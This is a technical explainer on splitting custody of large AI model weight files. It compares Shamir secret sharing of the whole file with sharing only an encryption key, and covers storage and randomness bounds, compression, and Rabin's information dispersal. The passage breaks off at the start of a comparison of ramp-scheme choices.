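# Secret sharing a model's weight file or only its encryption key

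## What is being split, and who is the attacker?

In threshold custody, several people or organisations jointly control a secret. Each of n holders keeps one piece, called a share. Any t holders can recover the secret together, but fewer than t cannot. This is usually written "t of n", where t is the threshold, and any group of at least t holders is a quorum. Cryptographers devised the first such methods in the late 1970s, mostly for short secrets such as encryption keys.

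The weight file of a large AI model is a much longer secret. It contains the numbers (parameters, or weights) that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without asking the owner. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, treats weights as the core intellectual property of an AI system and recommends encrypting them in storage and in transit. The owner must then decide who keeps the key, and may want threshold custody if they trust no single employee or site with it.

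The owner can either split the weight file itself among the holders, or encrypt the file and split only the key. On the day of the split, both methods prevent any two of five holders from recovering the model. They may not protect it equally well against an attacker who copies the stored data first and reaches the holders months later.

### How big a weight file is

The file's size is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. One trillion parameters take 1 TB at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 2 TB at 16 bits, a common precision for training.

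Published models support this. Mistral Large 4, an open model that the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, according to its documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. At 8 bits each, they would take up 1,050 GB. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a firm that publishes compressed versions of open models, lists the 8-bit file at 1,115 GB, about 6% more. The file is probably larger because the usual 8-bit layout for such files adds a 16-bit scale factor to every block of 32 numbers. This brings the average to 8.5 bits per parameter and the total to 1,116 GB.

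Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a small download for its parameter count because Moonshot AI stores the weights in a 4-bit format. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The extra half bit presumably goes on scale factors and on parts of the model that stay at higher precision. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) counted 96 pieces in the download, most of them about 16 GB. This hardly matters for custody, since the owner can treat the pieces as one long string of bytes.

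Anyone may download these two models, so nobody needs to guard them. They are useful as size references because companies that keep their weights private seldom say how large they are.

Each compressed copy of the model is another weight file that needs the same protection as the original, because a thief can do very well with a file a fraction of the full size. Unsloth found that a 605 GB version of Mistral Large 4 gives the same most likely next token (the next word or piece of a word) as the original 97.8% of the time, and a 233 GB version does so 90.6% of the time.

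### A short key for a long file

In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The strongest version of AES, the standard cipher, uses a 32-byte key. It turns a 2 TB weight file into a ciphertext of practically the same length, which is unreadable without the key. The file is 62.5 billion times as long as the key, which a person could write on a card as 64 characters.

There are 2^256 possible keys, roughly 10^77, so trying them all is hopeless, but a cleverer attack might exist. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, a paper on archives that must keep secrets for decades, point out that AES has not been proven secure. Cryptographers have good reason to assume it is, because two decades of attempts have produced no practical attack.

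The difference has a precise form. Suppose an attacker picks two files of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The owner encrypts one of them under a random key k, and the attacker applies some procedure A to the ciphertext, which outputs 0 or 1 as a guess. The encryption is secure up to a small number ε if, for every pair of files and every permitted procedure A,

|Pr[A(Enc_k(m₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(Enc_k(m₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε.

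In words, the attacker's guess hardly depends on which file the owner encrypted. The type of security depends on which procedures A the attacker may use. If A may be any function, however long it takes to compute, the security is information-theoretic. If A must be an efficient procedure (formally, a randomised one that runs in polynomial time), the security is computational, and it lasts only as long as nobody finds an efficient procedure for breaking the cipher.

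The one-time pad is the simplest example of information-theoretic security. The owner draws a completely random key as long as the message and combines the two bit by bit with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. For example, the four-bit file 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. An attacker who sees 1101 and tries all sixteen keys will get each of the sixteen possible four-bit files exactly once, so they can't tell which one is the original.

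The same holds at any length. For a message m and a ciphertext c of L bits, exactly one key, k = m ⊕ c, encrypts m to c, and the owner draws that key with probability 2^−L. Every message is therefore equally likely to produce the ciphertext that the attacker holds. The two probabilities in the formula are equal and ε is zero, which is called perfect secrecy.

An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a 32-byte key by exhaustive search. A 2 TB file has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so there are 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible files of that length, but decrypting with every key yields at most 2^256 of them. Almost every wrong key gives noise, while the right one gives a model that runs, so the attacker would recognise it. No cipher with a short key can therefore give a long file information-theoretic security.

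The pad's guarantee requires 2 TB of fresh random bits, which the owner may use only once and must guard as closely as the file. This makes it nearly useless as encryption, because an owner who can keep a 2 TB pad safe could have kept the file safe. It makes more sense as a way to split custody, where one holder keeps the pad and another keeps the ciphertext. Each then has 2 TB of random bits that reveal nothing alone, but the two together can rebuild the file, so this is already a 2-of-2 scheme. Smith and colleagues describe Shamir's secret sharing, which uses polynomials and allows any threshold, as a generalisation of the one-time pad.

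Shares, like ciphertexts, can have perfect or computational security. Hugo Krawczyk's 1993 paper *Secret Sharing Made Short* defines what it means in each case for t − 1 shares to give "no information" about the secret. Under perfect security, any t − 1 shares have exactly the same probability distribution whatever the secret is. Under computational security, the distributions may differ, but no efficient procedure can tell them apart.

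### Sharing the file, sharing the key

The example from here on is a 2 TB weight file, which holds one trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Five holders, A to E, each have a share, and any three of them can recover the model, so t = 3, n = 5, and there are ten possible trios. If two holders lose their shares or refuse to cooperate, the remaining three can still recover the model, while two corrupt holders are one share short of recovering it. Krawczyk illustrates his scheme with the same numbers, using five servers that share a confidential database, where no two may learn anything without a third.

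Sharing the file means splitting all 2 TB of weights with perfect secrecy. Each holder stores one share, which is as long as the file, and there is no encryption key. An attacker who obtains two shares learns nothing about the weights except their length, even with unlimited computing power.

To share the key, the owner encrypts the file once, splits the 32-byte key into five shares, and then erases both the key and the unencrypted file. The ciphertext goes into ordinary storage, at one site or several, and the holders keep only their key shares. Two key shares reveal nothing about the key, again whatever the attacker's computing power. But an attacker who has the ciphertext can ignore the holders and attack the cipher, so the arrangement as a whole is only computationally secure.

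In practice the contrast is slightly less sharp, because the owner usually sends the shares to the holders over an encrypted connection. If someone records that traffic and the connection's cipher later fails, three recorded shares are a quorum. Krawczyk notes in a footnote that most real implementations of perfect secret sharing end up with computational secrecy, for instance because the dealer encrypts the shares for distribution. An owner who wants the full guarantee has to carry the shares by hand or use another channel that doesn't rely on a cipher.

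### Who is involved

Apart from the owner, there are three roles. Storage sites keep the bulk data. Holders keep the shares. Loading machines reassemble the model and run it.

When the owner shares the file, each holder stores a 2 TB share, so the holders are also the storage sites. When the owner shares only the key, one party can store the encrypted file while others hold the key shares. For example, a cloud provider might keep the ciphertext while five company officers each keep a 32-byte share in a safe. The provider's security is then largely independent of the officers' security, and an attacker can target them separately and at different times.

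### The two-step attack

The attack that matters most for the comparison has two steps. First the attacker copies stored data. Later, one by one, the attacker compromises holders until there are enough for a quorum. To compromise a holder is to obtain whatever that holder keeps on that day, whether by malware, burglary, bribery or a court order. In the running example the days might fall like this:

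| Day | What the attacker does | Holders compromised so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies bulk data from a storage site | none, if the data is ciphertext |
| 100 | Compromises holder A | 1 |
| 200 | Compromises holder B | 2 |
| 300 | Compromises holder C | 3, a quorum |

The exact days are arbitrary, but their order and the gaps between them matter. Copying the 2 TB file on day 0 takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice for 300 days. An owner who suspects something has those 300 days to act, for example by refreshing the shares (replacing them with new random ones for the same secret) or by re-encrypting the file under a new key.

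If the owner shared the key, the attacker gets the whole ciphertext on day 0 but no key share. If the owner shared the file, the shares are the only bulk data, so copying a site's disks compromises that holder, and the count in the last column starts at one. The attacker could copy two sites on day 0 and still be short of a quorum.

Security engineers already worry about a similar attack, "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later", in which someone steals ciphertext today and waits for the cipher to break. Smith and colleagues call it a showstopper for archives that depend on encryption, and note that re-encrypting the archive does not protect the portion already stolen. Both attacks begin with stealing ciphertext, but the two-step attacker then waits for people and safes to fail rather than the cipher, though one attacker could wait for both.

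The second step also has a standard model, the mobile adversary of Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung, which Smith and colleagues adopt. This attacker controls only a limited number of sites at a time but can move from site to site over the years. Holder A may have changed the locks by day 200 of the timeline, but the attacker still has the copy made on day 100. A rule such as "never more than two holders compromised at once" therefore protects the model only if something makes old shares useless before the attacker has collected enough of them. The attacker may also choose each target based on what the earlier ones yielded. Krawczyk allows for this in a stronger version of his definition, where the attacker picks each share to open after seeing the previous ones. His scheme also meets that version, for up to t − 1 shares.

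### Where custody stops

All of this protects the file while it is stored. To use the model, a loading machine has to collect three shares, rebuild the file or the key, and put the unencrypted weights into memory. The weights may then be spread across the memory of many chips. According to 爱范儿, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. Neither arrangement stops an attacker who controls the cluster while it runs from reading the weights, because the attacker doesn't need shares from any of the holders.

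A machine that rebuilds the 32-byte key is a similar weak spot. While it holds the whole key, an attacker who breaks into it gets what they would get by compromising three holders. The owner can have the machine erase the key after decryption, but the decrypted weights remain.

Threshold custody is therefore most useful for idle copies, such as backups, retired models, and finished models that the owner has not yet released. A model that serves users around the clock is always unencrypted somewhere, so threshold custody protects only its other copies.

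## Why does splitting the file with perfect secrecy multiply storage?

Splitting the file with perfect secrecy gives every holder a share as long as the file, so five holders of shares in a 2 TB file store 10 TB in total. The standard method dates from 1979, and a 1983 proof shows that no other perfectly secret method can use shorter shares.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. If the cabinet should open for any three of five holders, it needs ten locks, one for each pair of holders. Each holder carries the keys to the six locks whose pair does not include them, so any two holders together lack exactly one key and any three have them all.

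An owner could split a 2 TB weight file among five holders by drawing nine random 2 TB strings, choosing a tenth so that the exclusive-or of all ten gives the file, and giving each holder six of the ten. Any two holders together would still be missing one string, which hides the file perfectly. But each holder would store 12 TB, for a total of 60 TB, which is six times what Shamir's scheme needs.

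### Sharing one block

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, t points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1, while t − 1 points leave infinitely many possibilities. To share a number s, the owner draws random coefficients a₁ to a_{t−1}, forms the polynomial

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_{t−1}x^{t−1},

and gives holder number i the value q(i). The secret is the constant term, q(0), which nobody receives.

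With ordinary numbers, the shares would reveal something about the secret, since a large secret tends to produce large shares. Shamir therefore calculates modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 then form a field, meaning that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them (except by zero) always gives another number in the set.

In a 3-of-5 example with p = 17, the owner splits the four-bit block 1011, which is the number 11, and draws a₁ = 8 and a₂ = 5.

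| Holder | x | 11 + 8x + 5x² | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 47 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 80 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 123 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 176 | 6 |

Three holders rebuild the block by multiplying each of their shares by a fixed number and adding the results. Holder i's multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two holders j. For A, B and C, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 3·7 − 3·13 + 12 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. For C, D and E, they are 10, −15 and 6, and the sum is 120 − 60 + 36 = 96, which is again 11 modulo 17. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so the loading machine can compute them once and use them for every block in the file.

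Now suppose an attacker has the shares of A and B, 7 and 13. If C's share is c, the block is 3·7 − 3·13 + c, which is c − 1 modulo 17. The attacker doesn't know c, and each possible block goes with a different value of it. Five of the sixteen possible blocks look like this:

| Candidate block | a₁ | a₂ | C's share would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
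| 11 (the real one) | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

In every row, A's share is 7 and B's is 13. The owner draws each pair of coefficients with the same probability, 1 in 289, so the two shares fit all the candidate blocks equally well. An attacker may still consider some blocks more likely than others, knowing beforehand that small parameters are more common than large ones, but the two shares add nothing to that knowledge.

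The row for block 1 has a₂ = 0, so its "parabola" is a straight line. The owner has to allow this, because if they redrew whenever a₂ came out as zero, A and B could rule out block 1.

### From one block to a trillion

Shamir advises splitting long data into blocks and sharing each one separately. The field must have more elements than there are holders, and he notes that 16-bit arithmetic is enough for up to 64,000 holders. A single parameter is therefore a convenient block in a file of 16-bit parameters.

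The number of values a share can take modulo a prime doesn't fit neatly into a whole number of bits. In the example above, a share can take 17 values, one more than four bits can hold. A prime that is too small also reveals information about the secret. *An Earlier Mistake of Mine*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, describes how the lecturer once shared the five-bit secret 10100 modulo 23, so every player could tell that the secret was not 24 or above. The mathematically clean solution is a field with exactly 2^16 elements, where addition is exclusive-or. Every 16-bit string is an element, so the share of a 16-bit parameter is exactly 16 bits long.

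The owner also needs fresh coefficients for every block. If the owner reused the same a₁ and a₂, a holder could subtract one of their share values from another to cancel the random part and get the difference between the two parameters. A single holder could then work out the entire file except for one unknown 16-bit number, and try all 65,536 possibilities for it.

When each block uses fresh coefficients, the secrecy of a single block extends to the whole file. Each of the five holders stores a trillion 16-bit values, or 2 TB, so the total is 10 TB, the same 400% increase that Krawczyk gives for his five servers. Rebuilding the 2 TB file requires reading three shares, or 6 TB. Total storage is n times the file size for any threshold t, but a rebuild has to read t times the file size.

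Smith and colleagues point out that splitting the file with perfect secrecy takes as much storage as ordinary replication but survives fewer losses. In return for secrecy, the owner of five 3-of-5 shares can lose only two of them and still recover the file, whereas five plain copies would survive the loss of any four.

### Why the shares cannot be shorter

Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983) showed in *On Secret Sharing Systems* that no scheme can use less space than the polynomials if t holders can recover the secret and t − 1 learn nothing.

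Suppose A and B combine their shares before C arrives. They know nothing about the file yet, so every file is still possible. Each possible value of C's share would lead them to exactly one file, so C's share must have at least as many possible values as there are possible files. In the toy example, there are sixteen possible blocks and sixteen possible values for C's share. Any holder could be the last to arrive, so the same is true of every share.

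The lecture slides turn this into an attack on a share that is one bit too short. A and B try every share C could have and list the file each one would give. If the file has L bits and C's share has L − 1, they get at most 2^(L−1) candidates and can rule out at least half of all files. Perfect secrecy has to hold against attackers with unlimited time, so this attack breaks it even though no computer could ever finish the search for a 2 TB file.

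The version of Karnin and colleagues uses entropy, which also covers files that are not all equally likely. The entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. It is roughly the average number of bits needed to record X. If X is certain, the entropy is zero, and if X is an L-bit string with all strings equally likely, it is L. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

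Let S be the file and V₁, …, V_t any t shares. The two requirements of a threshold scheme are then

H(S | V₁, …, V_t) = 0 and H(S | V₁, …, V_{t−1}) = H(S).

In words, t shares determine the file, and t − 1 shares leave the uncertainty about it unchanged. The last share therefore removes all H(S) bits of uncertainty at once. This reduction is called the mutual information between the file and the last share, given the other shares, and written I(S; V_t | V₁, …, V_{t−1}). A share cannot provide more information than it has uncertainty of its own, so

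H(V_t) ≥ I(S; V_t | V₁, …, V_{t−1}) = H(S | V₁, …, V_{t−1}) − H(S | V₁, …, V_t) = H(S).

Perfect secrecy requires each share to have at least as much entropy as the file, H(S). A string of L bits has at most L bits of entropy, so each share must be at least H(S) bits long. If the file is incompressible, H(S) equals its length, and Shamir's scheme meets the bound exactly.

No kind of rule needs less storage than a plain threshold. Capocelli, De Santis and colleagues (1993), in *On the Size of Shares for Secret Sharing Schemes*, studied a rule for four holders in which the only pairs that can open the secret are A and B, B and C, and C and D. They proved that B or C must store a share at least 50% longer than the secret. For an incompressible 2 TB file, that share would be at least 3 TB.

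An owner who wants shorter shares has to accept weaker secrecy, either by letting small groups of shareholders learn something about the file, as ramp schemes do, or by relying on a cipher.

### What compression can save

The bound applies to the entropy of the file, which may be less than its length. Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025) note this in a footnote to *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* and then assume that the owner has already compressed the secret. Compression has to come before splitting because Shamir's shares look like random noise, which no program can compress.

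How much weights compress depends mainly on their number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the order of magnitude) and seven for the mantissa (the digits). Most trained weights fall within a few orders of magnitude, so some exponents are far more common than others. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the seven most frequent exponents cover over 95% of the weights in leading open models. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.7 to 3.3 bits of entropy in the eight exponent bits, while the sign and mantissa were almost completely random. Each 16-bit weight therefore holds roughly 10.7 to 11.3 bits of information.

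Better compression software is unlikely to improve on this by much. *LCT* (2026) calculates that numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 have 10.46 bits of entropy, so trained weights are about as compressible as random numbers with a similar distribution. A program might still exploit patterns between neighbouring weights. Bravo and colleagues tested this by treating two or four exponents as one symbol, which saved at most 0.43 bits per exponent.

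At these compression rates, the 2 TB file in the example shrinks to about 1.3 to 1.4 TB, and its five shares total about 6.7 to 7.1 TB. Compression saves the owner about a third of the storage, but the shares still total five times the size of the compressed file.

Compression saves less space on formats with fewer bits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, compressed 8-bit language models by 9.8% to 14.8%, with DeepSeek-R1 shrinking from 623 GB to 530 GB. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, saved 17% on an 8-bit Llama model.

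The evidence conflicts for 4-bit weights. Heilper and Singer found that the 4-bit values looked uniformly random. They could compress only the scale factors stored alongside them, which saved about 5% of a 4-bit DeepSeek-R1. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* that some plain 4-bit formats take up six to ten times as much space as their entropy requires.

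The difference probably comes from scaling. Without separate scale factors for small groups of weights, a few very large weights stretch the range, and most of the others round to the same handful of values. Tan and colleagues find that formats with group scaling use only 1.1 to 1.3 times the necessary space, much closer to Heilper and Singer's result. Compression is therefore unlikely to shrink a well-made 4-bit model much.

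These measurements mostly treat each weight as a separate random draw, so the true entropy could be lower. In principle, someone who knew the training code, the data and every random choice in training could recompute the weights, and for them the file would have no entropy. But an owner who relied on this would have to retrain the model every time they rebuilt the file.

Compression also leaks a little information about the file's contents, because the length of a share reveals how well the file compressed. The owner can avoid this by padding the compressed file to a length fixed in advance.

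### Four terabytes of random numbers

Shamir's scheme uses t − 1 random coefficients for each block. With t = 3, each parameter needs two random 16-bit numbers, which add up to 4 TB of random data for the uncompressed file.

This randomness is also unavoidable. In *On the Dealer's Randomness Required in Secret Sharing Schemes*, Blundo, Giorgio Gaggia and Stinson measure a scheme's randomness as the entropy of all the shares for someone who knows the secret, divided by the entropy of the secret. A general result in their paper implies that this ratio is at least t − 1 for a threshold scheme.

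This follows from the bound on share size. Taken together, A's and B's shares are independent of the file, so knowing the file does not make them more predictable. Each share also has at least a file's worth of uncertainty, even for someone who knows the other. All that uncertainty has to come from the owner's random numbers. Csirmaz uses the same principle in *The dealer's random bits in perfect secret sharing schemes* to show that some more complicated access rules require far more randomness.

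The five shares take up 10 TB. If the file is incompressible, they contain only 6 TB of information, made up of the 2 TB file and 4 TB of random coefficients. Any three shares contain all of it, so three holders can compute the other two shares as well as the file.

Few computers can supply 4 TB of truly random bits quickly, so they normally use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream that looks random. The random-number service built into an operating system typically works this way, with a new seed from time to time. Shares made with that service will pass statistical tests but won't have perfect secrecy.

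Suppose all 4 TB of coefficients come from one 32-byte seed, and an attacker with unlimited computing power has only A's share. For each possible seed, the attacker can generate the coefficients a₁ and a₂ for every block and subtract them from A's share to get a candidate file. There are at most 2^256 candidates, as with a 32-byte cipher key, and only the right one runs. An attacker who also has B's share can test each seed without running the candidate file, by checking whether the seed reproduces that share.

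If the shares are made with a pseudorandom generator, the scheme is only computationally secure, and it remains safe as long as nobody finds a faster way to break the generator than trying every seed. Krawczyk's footnote on real implementations gives pseudorandom shares as an example of this, alongside encrypted delivery. A better generator would not restore perfect secrecy, because shares made from a 32-byte seed have at most 256 bits of entropy to someone who knows the file, and perfect secrecy for this file requires 3.2 × 10^13 bits if it is incompressible.

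The shortcut also weakens the threshold. Anyone who obtains the seed, perhaps from the machine that made the shares, needs only one share to recover the model. The owner would still be storing 10 TB, but without perfect secrecy. To keep perfect secrecy, they need a physical source of randomness. One that produced a gigabit per second would take about nine hours to supply the 4 TB.

### Two holders

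When there are only two holders and both must be present, the owner can use a one-time pad instead of polynomials. One holder keeps the pad, and the other keeps the file combined with it. The 2 TB file then takes up 4 TB in total and uses 2 TB of random bits. Both amounts are the minimum that the two bounds allow for an incompressible file.

Karnin and colleagues describe the same method for any number of holders who must all take part. Everyone but the last holder gets a random string, and the last gets the sum of those strings and the secret. The method works on single bits, whereas Shamir's needs a field with more elements than there are holders. Losing any one share destroys the secret, a risk Karnin and colleagues call the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards.

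If there are two holders and the owner generates the pad from a 32-byte seed, the first holder can store the seed instead of the 2 TB pad, because the seed is enough to produce the pad again. The second holder still stores 2 TB, which is unreadable without the seed. This is ordinary encryption, with one holder keeping the key and the other keeping the ciphertext.

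## What does Rabin's information dispersal save, and what does it reveal?

In the 3-of-5 Shamir scheme, each polynomial has three coefficients. One is a parameter of the model, and the other two are random numbers that hide it. Information dispersal, which the computer scientist Michael Rabin introduced in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989), uses all three coefficients for data. The five holders then store a total of 3.33 TB instead of 10 TB, but every fragment reveals something about the weights.

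### How dispersal works

The owner starts with a matrix, a table of numbers with n rows and t columns. Any t of its rows must form an invertible square, so that someone who has the results of a multiplication can work back to the inputs. The next steps, as Rabin sets them out in *Scheme for information dispersal and reconstruction*, his patent on the method, are to cut the file into groups of t symbols and multiply each group by the matrix. For the group s₁, …, s_t, holder i receives

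c_i = a_{i1}s₁ + a_{i2}s₂ + … + a_{it}s_t,

where a_{i1}, …, a_{it} is row i of the matrix. To rebuild the file, a loading machine collects fragments from t holders, inverts the square made of their t rows, and multiplies each set of t values by the inverse. It has to compute the inverse only once for the whole file.

Krawczyk outlines a simple way to choose the matrix. Each group gives the coefficients of a polynomial, and holder i receives the polynomial's value at x = i. With t = 3, row i of the matrix is 1, i, i².

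Suppose a file begins with the four-bit blocks 11, 8 and 5. The Shamir example used the same numbers, with 11 as the secret block and 8 and 5 as random coefficients. The polynomial is again 11 + 8x + 5x², so modulo 17 the holders A to E get the same values: 7, 13, 12, 4 and 6. These five values now carry three blocks of the file instead of one.

A, B and C have the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 9). Inverting that square modulo 17 gives the multipliers in this table:

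| Block | Multipliers for A, B and C | Sum | Modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 3, 14, 1 | 3·7 + 14·13 + 1·12 = 215 | 11 |
| s₂ | 6, 4, 7 | 6·7 + 4·13 + 7·12 = 178 | 8 |
| s₃ | 9, 16, 9 | 9·7 + 16·13 + 9·12 = 379 | 5 |

The top row is the calculation that recovers Shamir's secret, since 14 equals −3 modulo 17. In Shamir's scheme the other two rows would recover the random coefficients, which nobody needs, but in dispersal those rows recover two more blocks.

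### What it saves

Each fragment is |F|/t long, where |F| is the length of the file, so the fragments total n|F|/t. For the 2 TB weight file, each holder stores 0.67 TB and all the holders together store 3.33 TB. The owner needs no random numbers, whereas Shamir's scheme uses 4 TB of them, and a rebuild reads 2 TB instead of the 6 TB that Shamir's scheme reads. Three plain copies would also protect against any two losses, but would take 6 TB. No method that survives the same losses can use less than 3.33 TB, because any three fragments must together contain the whole file.

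Dispersal is a form of erasure coding, which adds redundancy to a file so that it survives the loss of some pieces. The backup company Backblaze, which describes erasure coding as standard practice in reliable storage, cuts each customer file into 17 pieces and adds three more. Any 17 of the 20 are enough to rebuild the file, and the overhead is about 18%. Resch and Plank, in *AONT-RS*, describe a broadcasting museum that spreads 40 TB of recordings over eight American sites, using 64 TB of disk so that any 10 of every 16 pieces are enough. A weight file in ordinary cloud storage may well be dispersed already, for reliability rather than secrecy.

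### What a fragment reveals

With dispersal, A and B together can rule out nearly all possible values of the data. Three four-bit blocks have 4,096 possible values. A's fragment value of 7 leaves 241 of them, and adding B's 13 leaves only 15. A and B held the same numbers in the Shamir example but could not rule out any value of the secret block, because Shamir's scheme uses random coefficients and dispersal does not.

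Real weights make this worse, because they contain less information than their length suggests. By Bravo and colleagues' compression figures, a 16-bit parameter holds about 10.7 to 11.3 bits of information, so a group of three holds about 32 to 34 bits. Two fragments supply up to 32 bits about each group. For each group, an attacker with both fragments could list the 65,536 sets of weights that fit, rank them by plausibility, and often find the right one near the top. A few accelerators could do this for all of the roughly 333 billion groups. It is uncertain how well a model rebuilt from such guesses would run, but two of five holders would be much closer to the model than the threshold of three suggests.

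The owner can remove this weakness by compressing the file before dispersing it. Each fragment then shrinks to about 0.45 TB, and two fragments hold roughly two thirds of the file's information instead of nearly all of it.

Fragments also let an attacker check guesses. Kapusta, Memmi and Noura (2017), in *An Efficient Keyless Fragmentation Algorithm for Data Protection*, point out that anyone who knows the matrix can test whether a fragment comes from particular data. If the owner built the model by fine-tuning a public one (training it further on new data), the attacker can compute the public model's fragment with the same matrix and subtract it from the stolen fragment. Because dispersal is linear, the result is the fragment of the difference between the two models. It is zero wherever all three parameters in a group are unchanged and almost never zero elsewhere, so one fragment shows which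 parts of the model the owner retrained. Where only one parameter in a group has changed, the attacker has three candidates for the change, one for each position.

Fragments also preserve repetition. If the same three parameters occur twice, every fragment has the same value in both places. Kapusta and colleagues dispersed text samples from the French postal service and could still see the patterns of the text when they plotted a fragment. They compare this to a well-known misuse of block ciphers, encrypting each block separately under the same key, so that equal blocks give equal ciphertext. Trained weights repeat much less than text, since their low-order digits look random. But some owners prune a model by setting many parameters to zero, and a fragment would show where the long runs of zeros are.

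### When fragments contain exact pieces of the file

If the matrix is poorly chosen, fewer than t holders can recover part of the file exactly. Li (2012), in *On the Confidentiality of Information Dispersal Algorithms and Their Erasure Codes*, calls this weak confidentiality and shows that it happens when certain smaller square submatrices are not invertible.

The polynomial example is safe with holders numbered 1 to 5. If the owner had given B the number 16 instead of 2, B's value would have been 11 − 8 + 5 = 8, because 16 is the same as −1 modulo 17. A's value is 11 + 8 + 5, so subtracting B's value from A's gives twice the middle block. Together, A and B would know every third block of the file for certain.

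This accident can't happen for t = 3 in the field of 2^16 elements, which suits 16-bit parameters, but it can for t = 4, even with the most natural numbering. If three holders have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, they can multiply their values by 1, 2 and 3 respectively and add the results. This cancels three of the four coefficients and gives them one parameter in every four.

Rabin's patent describes a safer matrix, built from field elements x₁, …, x_n and y₁, …, y_t. The x's are all different, the y's are all different, and no x_i + y_j equals zero. Each entry is a_{ij} = 1/(x_i + y_j). This is a Cauchy matrix, so every square submatrix is invertible. Li proves that, with such a matrix, fewer than t fragments never reveal any segment of the file outright, and calls this strong confidentiality. The name suggests more protection than the definition guarantees, since the two fragments that cut 4,096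 candidates to 15 also meet it because they don't determine any single block.

Many storage systems leave the data undisguised. They use a systematic code, in which the first t fragments are the file cut into t pieces and only the remaining fragments are computed. A reader who finds those t fragments intact can join them without any arithmetic. In Backblaze's small worked example, the file "ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOP" is cut into four pieces, starting with "ABCD" and "EFGH", and two more are computed.

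A weight file usually stores whole layers one after another, often behind a header that lists each layer's name and shape. If the owner cuts the 2 TB file into three consecutive parts, holder A gets the header and the first third of the layers, in a form anyone can read. If the model has 90 layers of equal size, that is about 30 complete layers. They won't run as a language model on their own, but they reveal the model's design, and a competitor might use them as a starting point for training the rest. If the owner instead dealt out single parameters to the holders in turn, A would get a third of every layer, which is harder to use, though each number would still be exact.

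### Keeping the matrix secret

If an attacker needs the matrix to make sense of a fragment, the owner could try hiding the matrix. *SETH* (Bestavros, 1989), which describes a dispersal chip built at Harvard with Rabin's support, treats the matrix's rows as secret keys and states that fewer than t pieces reveal nothing about any part of the file. But the matrix for the chip's 2-of-4 scheme has only eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, so a computer can quickly try all four billion possibilities.

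A larger matrix would not help much if the owner used it for the whole file, because equal groups would still give equal values. The equations are also linear, so an attacker who knows a few groups can solve for the matrix. In the 3-of-5 scheme, three known groups are normally enough to work out a holder's row, and a file header with predictable contents could supply them.

According to Resch and Plank, Rabin suggested choosing the matrices at random. They reply that the owner then has to store the matrices, each n times as large as the data it processes. In the example, a group of three parameters needs a matrix of 15 numbers, so the matrices for a 2 TB file take up 10 TB. The owner would have to keep those 10 TB secret and safe from loss, on top of the 3.33 TB of fragments. Shamir's five shares also take up 10 TB, but the owner has nothing else to protect.

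A random matrix also has a small chance of not working. Rabin gives the probability that a random square matrix is invertible as nearly 1 − 1/q for a field of q elements. With 2^16 elements, any given three holders would be unable to rebuild about five million of the 333 billion groups, so the owner would have to test each matrix and redraw the bad ones. To keep less secret data, the owner could generate the matrices from a short secret seed, but secrecy would then depend on a pseudorandom generator, and it is simpler to encrypt the file and disperse the ciphertext.

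### Ramp schemes

*Security of Ramp Schemes* (Blakley and Meadows, 1985) studies the range between dispersal, which has no random coefficients, and Shamir's scheme, which has t − 1. In a ramp scheme, any t holders can recover the file and any p holders learn nothing about it, where p can be anything from 0 to t − 1. Cryptographers also call this packed secret sharing, because the owner packs several blocks of data into one polynomial.

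*CDStore* (Li, Qin and Lee, 2015) describes a scheme in which the owner divides the file into t − p equal pieces, adds p random pieces of the same size, and disperses all t pieces together. *Optimal Ramp Schemes and Related Combinatorial Objects* (Stinson, 2017) presents the polynomial version, in which the first t − p coefficients are data and the last p are random. Each share is as long as one piece, |F|/(t − p).

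Shares can't be any shorter. The counting argument for Shamir's scheme applies again, except that the last t − p shares now together determine the file, so their combined length must be at least the length of the file.

For the 2 TB weight file with t = 3 and n = 5, the choices are:

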